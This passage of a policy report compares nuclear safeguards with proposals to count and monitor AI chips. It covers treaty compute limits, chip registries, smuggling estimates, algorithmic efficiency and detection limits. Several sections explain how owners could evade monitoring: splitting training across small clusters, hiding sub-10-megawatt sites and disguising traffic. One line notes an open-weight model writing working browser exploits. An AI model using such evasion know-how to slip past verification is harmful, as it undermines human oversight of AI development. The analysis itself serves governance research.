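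American government auditors had more basic doubts. In 2001 they reported that most participants worked on the projects part-time and that the State Department could not monitor what they did for the rest of the week. In 2007 they found that, in a related Energy Department programme, more than half the scientists in the projects they reviewed had not claimed any experience with weapons. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. Nobody has established how many scientists would have gone abroad without the payments, so the effect on any country's capability is unknown.

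### Killing them

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four scientists and engineers in Tehran, most of whom had links to the nuclear programme. They wounded another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a former head of the Physics Research Centre, was shot dead in November 2020. Western governments regarded him as the leader of Iran's past weapons work, and the IAEA had been asking for years to interview him. Iran blamed Israel for the killings.

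In June 2025 Israel attacked scientists openly. Its ambassador in Paris, Joshua Zarka, said it had killed at least 14, and Abbasi was among the dead. Zarka argued that losing the whole group at once had set Iran back by years. David Lammy, then the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built over decades. Some analysts similarly argued that the documents survived and a younger generation could learn from them.

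Iran's enrichment programme kept growing during the earlier killings. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges after 2010 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death. This growth is a poor test of what the killings achieved, because some of the victims mattered mainly for their knowledge of weapons, and American intelligence agencies believed Iran had halted its organised weapons work in 2003. If the attacks destroyed tacit knowledge, the loss might not show until Iran tried to build a bomb. Zarka may be right about the delay, but no outsider can measure it.

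The killings have also made interviews harder to get. Fakhrizadeh can no longer explain what his centre was buying in the 1990s, and his surviving colleagues have good reason to keep their names off any list. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of exposing scientists by leaking their identities, but have not published proof. Even if the agency has leaked nothing, a register of scientists could help someone kill them, so the IAEA would have to persuade governments and the scientists that it could keep the names secret.

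## Could AI chips be counted as nuclear material is?

Most proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) start, as nuclear safeguards did, with something physical that inspectors could count. Inspectors would count the computer chips that companies use to build AI models, rather than uranium and plutonium. Specialists call the computing power of these chips "compute".

### Training compute, chips and data centres

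An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training a model means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

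Ordinary processors would be far too slow for this, so companies use AI chips, which do a great many simple calculations at once. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power the industry has. Epoch AI usually measures computing power in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

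A data centre holds thousands of these chips, with the cables that let them work on one model and the equipment to cool them. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts of electricity, by the conversion that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use. Its training compute depends on its size and on how long it runs:

**Training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training**

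### The case for compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on earlier research to give three reasons for governing AI through compute: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Training data, algorithms and finished models lack this combination, mainly because people can copy them.

Large AI training runs can be detected because they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of power. Smaller runs are harder to detect this way. Training BLOOM, an open research model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, which a large office building can also draw. Inspectors also cannot use a power meter to tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation. The same study found no published estimate of how often inspectors relying on power use would raise a false alarm, whereas the IAEA has worked with false-alarm rates for decades.

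Compute is excludable because governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Export controls explain only part of this gap, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

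The compute that went into a model can be calculated, in FLOP, from the number of chips, their useful speed and the running time. This figure is only a rough guide to what the model can do, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute.

Set against fissile material, chips share some of the useful properties:

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in every case? | Yes, for every nuclear weapon | Yes, for training today's most capable models, but the amount needed is falling |
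| Few producers? | About a dozen countries run enrichment plants | One company makes nearly all the advanced processors |
| Measurable? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Inspectors can count chips, but cannot see what they are calculating |
| Impossible to copy? | Yes | Yes for the chip, no for the model trained on it |
| Used up? | Yes, in a reactor or a weapon | No, a chip works for years and can train many models |
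| Civil use | Power stations mostly run on low-enriched uranium instead | Nearly all AI chips are in commercial use |

The row on civil use may cause negotiators the most trouble. Governments can treat highly enriched uranium as exceptional because a country can have a large nuclear power industry without it, but a large AI industry needs AI chips. The leading developers use only a minority of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the world total. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a few forbidden training runs among many ordinary uses of the chips.

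### More like a centrifuge than a kilogram of uranium

Chips are not consumed by use, so they resemble enrichment plants more than uranium. Engineers rate an enrichment plant by how much separation it can do in a year, and a data centre by its operations per second. The output of each depends on its capacity and running time, and the operator can make a harmless or a dangerous product with the same machines. A limit on training compute corresponds roughly to a limit on enrichment, such as the 20 per cent limit in the suppliers' 1978 guidelines.

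The resemblance ends when the product leaves the plant. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but a trained model is a computer file, which its owner can copy out of a data centre while keeping the original. In Iran before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA had lost count of the centrifuges but could still measure the uranium. Inspectors who only counted AI chips would not know what the chips had produced, so they would also have to check how the owners used them.

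### Baker's argument from nuclear verification

In 2023 Baker, then at Stanford University, found no earlier research that looked closely at what nuclear verification could teach negotiators of an AI treaty. Baker considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips and verification through mechanisms built into those chips. One of Baker's example rules would require developers to stop training a model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level.

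Baker asked whether each of the main problems that nuclear negotiators had faced would be worse for AI, and concluded that, with enough preparation, none would have to be harder than an obstacle that governments had already overcome.

Companies would worry that inspectors might expose their data and software. They might also have to reveal where their data centres are. Baker replied that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This reply has been less convincing since the bombing of Iran, whose government now argues that inspectors' findings could guide further attacks. A list of data centres could also help attackers, although the largest are hard to hide.

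Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear safeguards, if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres. Changes to the chips themselves would cost extra.

The remaining obstacle was the lack of precedents and legal powers. The nuclear record is encouraging on this point, because every strong system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards began with research reactors and later covered whole countries. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

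Baker therefore recommended that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and that governments set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend quickly if they later wanted to.

Baker also found that the strongest system of each type, including comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol, had no known major failures. This record offers only limited reassurance, because there were few known attempts at serious violations, and a government that plans to cheat can decline the stricter system, so its cheating would not count as a failure of that system. Baker conceded that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and so would probably tolerate less expense and intrusion than they had for nuclear weapons.

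### A draft agreement with numbers

The most detailed plan for counting chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), sets out a treaty to stop anyone from building such a system, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful states could join.

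The draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

To see how the limits fit together, suppose that an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is well below its rated maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days:

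| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 29,000 | 14 minutes | 1 day |
| 200,000 | 2 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The owner of 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, and the chips would be badly out of date by then. But the same owner could pass the lower limit in under three weeks. Between the two limits, the treaty would depend on small owners obeying the law, or on someone reporting those who don't.

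The five-year estimate also depends on the assumed speed. Developers can train with less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. If an H100 performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second this way, 16 of them would take about two years.

The large data centres are more worrying. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, had the capacity of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all of them could work efficiently on a single model, they would pass the banned level within an afternoon. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the chips at a site like Colossus continuously. The IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium would be far too slow.

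These limits are also strict compared with what companies have already done. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the banned level. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

As well as covering chips, the draft would ban some research, because developers could still improve their models through better algorithms. It would verify the ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. IAEA safeguards have never gone this far. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two, both with Scher as lead author, would monitor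 where researchers work. Seven included a registry of chip locations, and seven included on-site inspectors.

### How chip accountancy would work

Accounting for AI chips would begin at the factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore record nearly every new chip as it left the production line.

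Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If they are right, chips are easier to control at the source than enriched uranium, since Kemp found that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge. But China has its own supplier, Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, without inspectors in Chinese factories too, the United States would have to trust China's production figures.

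Each chip would then go into a registry with its identity, owner and location. When an owner sold a chip, registry staff would match the seller's report with the buyer's, as IAEA analysts match shipments of nuclear material with receipts. A chip would be removed from the registry only after someone had shown that it was destroyed or permanently disabled.

The registry would also have to include chips that companies already owned when the treaty began. Owners would declare most of these, but Scher and colleagues do not expect declarations to be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their plan would use sales records, power data, intelligence and surprise inspections to find the rest. The chips would go to declared data centres, much as safeguarded material stays in declared facilities.

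Inspectors at a data centre would count chips as separate items, like the 200 plutonium cans in the store, so the count should match the books exactly. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the owner has secretly replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to check 230 chips at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If the owner had replaced only 17, just enough to exceed the limit of 16, inspectors would need to check about 12,700. Checking every chip's identity electronically would be quicker, but inspectors would need to be sure that nobody could fake the replies.

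Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest step. Inspectors could first try to tell training from inference by measuring power use and the traffic between chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software trained to recognise these patterns has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results.

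A meter inside the chip would be more convenient. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Industrial countries resisted resident inspectors in their nuclear plants in 1970, and AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect.

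Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system could technically keep monitored chips from breaking an agreement, because inspectors could always have the power cut off as a last resort. That is true, but cutting the power would also stop all permitted work, so governments would be reluctant to do it on suspicion alone. Their assessment also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which did the most to shape nuclear safeguards.

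### Who owns the world's AI chips?

Nobody keeps an official record of AI chips, so the nearest substitute is Epoch AI's public data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million, or about 22 per cent, untraced.

The unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent rather than the physical chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which fits a total of 20.2 million. The distinction matters because newer chips are much faster. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, amounting to 2 million H100-equivalents. 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data,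 says that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power.

Counting H100-equivalents is a little like measuring the uranium-235 in a batch of uranium instead of weighing the whole batch. But a laboratory can measure enrichment, while the H100-equivalent comes from the manufacturer's specification. Epoch AI cautions that how useful a chip is depends on the task.

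The 20.2 million total is for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom's shipments in that quarter of 2026 equalled a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025. To keep up, an inspectorate would have to expand far faster than the IAEA ever has, or automate most of its work.

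The missing 22 per cent is a different kind of figure from material unaccounted for (MUF), though the two look similar. MUF is the difference between the books and a measured inventory, and there is no measured inventory here because nobody has counted the chips in the data centres for Epoch AI.

Even the total number of AI chips sold is an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chip companies do not consistently disclose how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. For most of its figures, the upper end of the likely range is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners by reconciling Nvidia's statements about its customers with outside estimates and company spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2025 from about 11 to 13 per cent because Meta's total investment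 had grown so quickly. These methods are sensible for research, but no safeguards inspector could accept a plutonium inventory compiled this way.

Most of the untraced chips are not missing. Their owners know what they have, and a treaty could require them to report it. About 1.12 million H100-equivalents belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI groups together instead of listing separately. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and unknown buyers. This second group includes CoreWeave, an American cloud company that had 850 megawatts of active data centres. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, CoreWeave alone would account for about a quarter of the 3.36 million.

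The 78 per cent figure, however, overstates how well the traced chips are accounted for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks neither where the chips are nor who uses them. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, for example, own most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, use to train their models. Koopmanschap and Barten add that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. For the other 85 per cent, an inspector might be able to identify the owner from this data, but not the building where the chips are kept.

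Epoch AI's estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on the definition used. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. The first figure is based on ownership and excludes smuggled chips, while the second is based on location and includes sales in 2026. Treaty negotiators would have to agree on such definitions before they could argue about a discrepancy.

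### Compute in current law

Some governments already regulate AI by training compute, but none counts chips to do so. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The Act's threshold is ten times the level at which the draft agreement would ban training.

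In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need at least 50,000 H100s, about 3,000 times the number that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law that applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

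These rules rely on companies' self-reported figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of checking a developer's compute figure or detecting an unreported training run. The equivalent under nuclear safeguards would be accepting an operator's records without ever checking the material itself.

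American export controls are closer to the trigger lists of the 1970s. They restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but they give officials no routine way to see where a chip goes after the sale or what its owner does with it. The United States can also change what it permits. It restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, but in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200.

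No treaty provides for counting AI chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist, and suggested that governments start with measures to build confidence and make their AI programmes more transparent. Baker had recommended much the same in 2023.

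## Where does the comparison between compute and fissile material fail?

A ban on training above a certain amount of compute works only as long as dangerous models need more than that amount, and the compute needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling fast. Nuclear safeguards can safely make the equivalent assumption about plutonium. The IAEA has counted 8 kilograms as a significant quantity for decades, and although critics dispute the figure, the physics behind it does not change.

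### A shrinking requirement

Developers get more out of each calculation by improving their algorithms and their training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets three estimates side by side, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months. Suppose it halves every eight months. A tenfold fall takes 3.32 halvings, or a little over two years:

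**8 months × log₂(10) = 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months**

The owner of 16 unmonitored H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level banned under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in a six-month run starting 27 months from now, or in an 18-day run starting 53 months from now.

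Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The rate is hard to measure because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, and models reach top scores on each test too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate of sixtyfold, based on the model that used the least compute to reach each level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, uses a more conservative figure of threefold.

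| Assumed rate | Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold | H100s needed in two years for a model that takes 10,000 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ho's range | 2× | 40 months | 2,500 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8× | 27 months | 1,250 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 3× | 25 months | 1,100 |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 12 months | 100 |
| High end of Ho's range | 50× | 7 months | 4 |

Nobody has shown that a rate like the one in the last row can continue for long. But even at the middle rates, members of an agreement would have to lower their limits every year or two to keep covering the same danger.

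The best reply is that small operators probably gain less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help larger training runs more. In one comparison, which Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Somebody with 16 chips would therefore miss much of the benefit. This evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results from there to 10²³ are extrapolated.

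Some of the savings also depend on other people's large training runs. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. If an agreement stopped the large runs, developers could distil only the large models that already exist.

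A limit on chips would do little to slow the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that went into two well-known models and estimates the hardware their inventors used. Half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer.

Training compute also leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable. After the main training run, developers train the model further on particular skills, in a stage called post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it focused more on post-training a smaller model. Scher and colleagues drafted a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training to address this problem. Users can also get better answers from a finished model by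 letting it compute for longer on each question. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results required a great deal of such computing, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

### Models that anyone can copy

Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, because they spread the work over many chips and save the model at intervals. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but just a few can run it. Inspectors can watch an operator dilute highly enriched uranium and measure the result, but they have no way to confirm that a developer who claims to have deleted a model has deleted every copy. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem.

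Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models take to match the best closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

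Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap on cyber skills at six to seven months in October. The model at the top of that ranking, GLM-5.3, is capable enough to worry about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

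If the best closed models had an ability for six months before governments decided it was too dangerous to allow, copies of an open-weight model with the same ability would probably already be on thousands of computers. In this respect, a model is more like a biological agent than like plutonium.

Barnett argues that an agreement has to prevent the training, because a trained model can be copied. Counting chips therefore matters more than it would if governments could recall a model. Governments also have to act before they know which model will be dangerous, and Barnett concedes that nobody can yet predict a system's abilities before training it. The delay in copying helps a little. Open-weight models are probably more than 93 days behind the best unreleased ones, because Raschka compares only models on public sale and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.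 Copies also need chips to run. A handful is enough for one copy, but serving millions of users takes large data centres, which inspectors could find.

### Chips that go missing

American export controls have shown how hard it is for a government to keep track of chips after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. A thousandth of these chips, working together, could reach the draft agreement's banned level in about six weeks.

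The estimate combines two methods. Epoch AI added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but the 90 per cent range for the combined figure is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and allowed for anything between 10 and 80 per cent.

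One case comes close to material unaccounted for in the nuclear sense, because the gap is between recorded receipts and an inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37 per cent of what the company received, but nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China.

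In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, in a case involving $2.5 billion of equipment. Fortune (2026) also describes smaller prosecutions, including one over 400 processors that prosecutors say went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. On 3 December senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on how many chips had been diverted, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, still lists the number as unresolved.

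Inspectors looking for smuggled chips would also lack one of the IAEA's best tools, environmental sampling. Chips give off no radiation and leave no particles like those that exposed Iran's tests at Kalaye, so inspectors could not distinguish an empty room that held 1,000 chips last month from any other empty room with a good power supply.

These findings are less damaging to a treaty than they look. The buyers are evading American law, and selling such chips inside China is legal, so the Chinese government has no reason to help Washington find the chips. A treaty would require China to declare the chips on its territory, however they got there. American officials would then have to decide whether to believe the declaration, without reliable export records for a third of the chips.

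Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who trained as a physicist and co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

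Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for. Nuclear inspectors rely partly on random or short-notice visits. The bill also covers only exported chips, and China would be unlikely to accept a system that located its chips but ignored those in the United States.

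Export policy keeps changing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

### Training in many places

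Someone who takes small amounts of plutonium from many stores has to bring it together before it is any use, whereas the chips that train a model can stay where they are. Developers now put them in one building because the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast cables, but engineers are finding ways for them to exchange less. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on this.

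Many small clusters, each within an agreement's rules, could together do what the rules forbid. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month if they lost no performance to slower connections. They would lose some, but better engineering is reducing the loss. Splitting up a training run would also make it harder to recognise from its power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the software used to recognise training becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers, and that a customer refused by one provider can divide the work among others.

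Barnett suggests several countermeasures, each of which would bring more ordinary computer owners under supervision. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the cluster size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, although a competent adversary might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could search for the people organising such a run.

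Restricting AI chips would be costly because they have so many ordinary uses. An article published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military programmes, and that AI has none. The article overstates this by saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. France does it commercially, but the contrast still holds because governments could close every reprocessing plant with little effect on electricity supply.

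A size threshold is a partial answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, to leave smaller users alone. That threshold is sensible while dangerous models need so many chips. If the requirement falls tenfold in 27 months, the threshold would have to drop into the range where universities and medium-sized companies work.

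### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the comparison

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reject the nuclear comparison altogether. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), they argue that AI has much wider uses than nuclear technology, that it has no input that others can be kept from getting, and that its strategic value comes in degrees.

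They use "excludable input" to mean something that a group of suppliers can withhold and nobody else can get. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only because outsiders cannot obtain plutonium or enriched uranium. Compute is the nearest equivalent in AI, but they think controls on it are too leaky and its suppliers' dominance too temporary for a cartel to work. Export controls give rivals a reason to develop substitutes, so the controls delay the spread of the technology but don't stop it. And if open-weight models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less need for large stocks of restricted chips.

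The claim that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials overstates the contrast with compute, because uranium ore is common. The plants that process it are scarce, but if Kemp is right about centrifuges, that scarcity is temporary too. The smuggling estimate can support either side, because the computing power that evaded the controls may have been a third of China's total but only 3 per cent of the world's.

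Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI improves by degrees is harder to answer. They compare AI with engines or electricity, where a better version is worth more than a worse one and no single step matters most. By contrast, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other states treat it. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, nothing in AI corresponds to the significant quantity. The existing proposals support their view. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban training above a fixed level, and the levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference that is wider than any disagreement among critics of the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure.

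Because the value of compute rises gradually, cheating is also less rewarding. A government that hid 1 per cent of its chips would gain a slight advantage, whereas one that hid 1 per cent of a large plutonium stock might have enough for a weapon. An AI inspectorate could therefore tolerate errors that would be unacceptable at a reprocessing plant, provided that AI resembles electricity. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting lead and so behave more like a bomb, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who want to count chips mostly do so because they take that possibility seriously, so the disagreement is mainly about whether AI has a threshold worth guarding. Horowitz and Kahn would put the effort into international standards like those for aviation and telecommunications.

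### What a satellite can see

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under control. They give inspectors three tasks: stop monitored chips from being misused, make sure that new chips reach monitored facilities, and find existing chips that are hidden.

They then consider how each task changes as the compute needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive, but a small monitored cluster is no harder to switch off than a large one. Tracking new chips from the factory stays feasible as long as few factories make them. Searching for hidden chips fails first, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

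The table combines their description of what an observer could notice with the time each facility would need to reach the draft agreement's banned level, assuming the same H100 speed as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days |
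| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts. In the test behind this figure, software that searched satellite images identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this one test and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would not help much with the small sites, because the world has perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts and millions of other businesses that draw a similar amount of power.

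These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice.

How serious this is depends on the compute limit. Two of the eight proposals would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would take almost eight years to reach that limit. But if the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, the same cluster could train one in a year, starting two years from now. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s could already exceed the limit within a month.

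The IAEA has the same weakness with undeclared plants, as it learned in Iraq and Iran. But a secret enrichment plant needs a supply of uranium, and it leaves particles that inspectors may find years later. A government usually needs years to build one and learn to run it. Someone with a hidden cluster could finish a training run in weeks and send the trained model abroad over the internet. Finding the chips after that would undo little.

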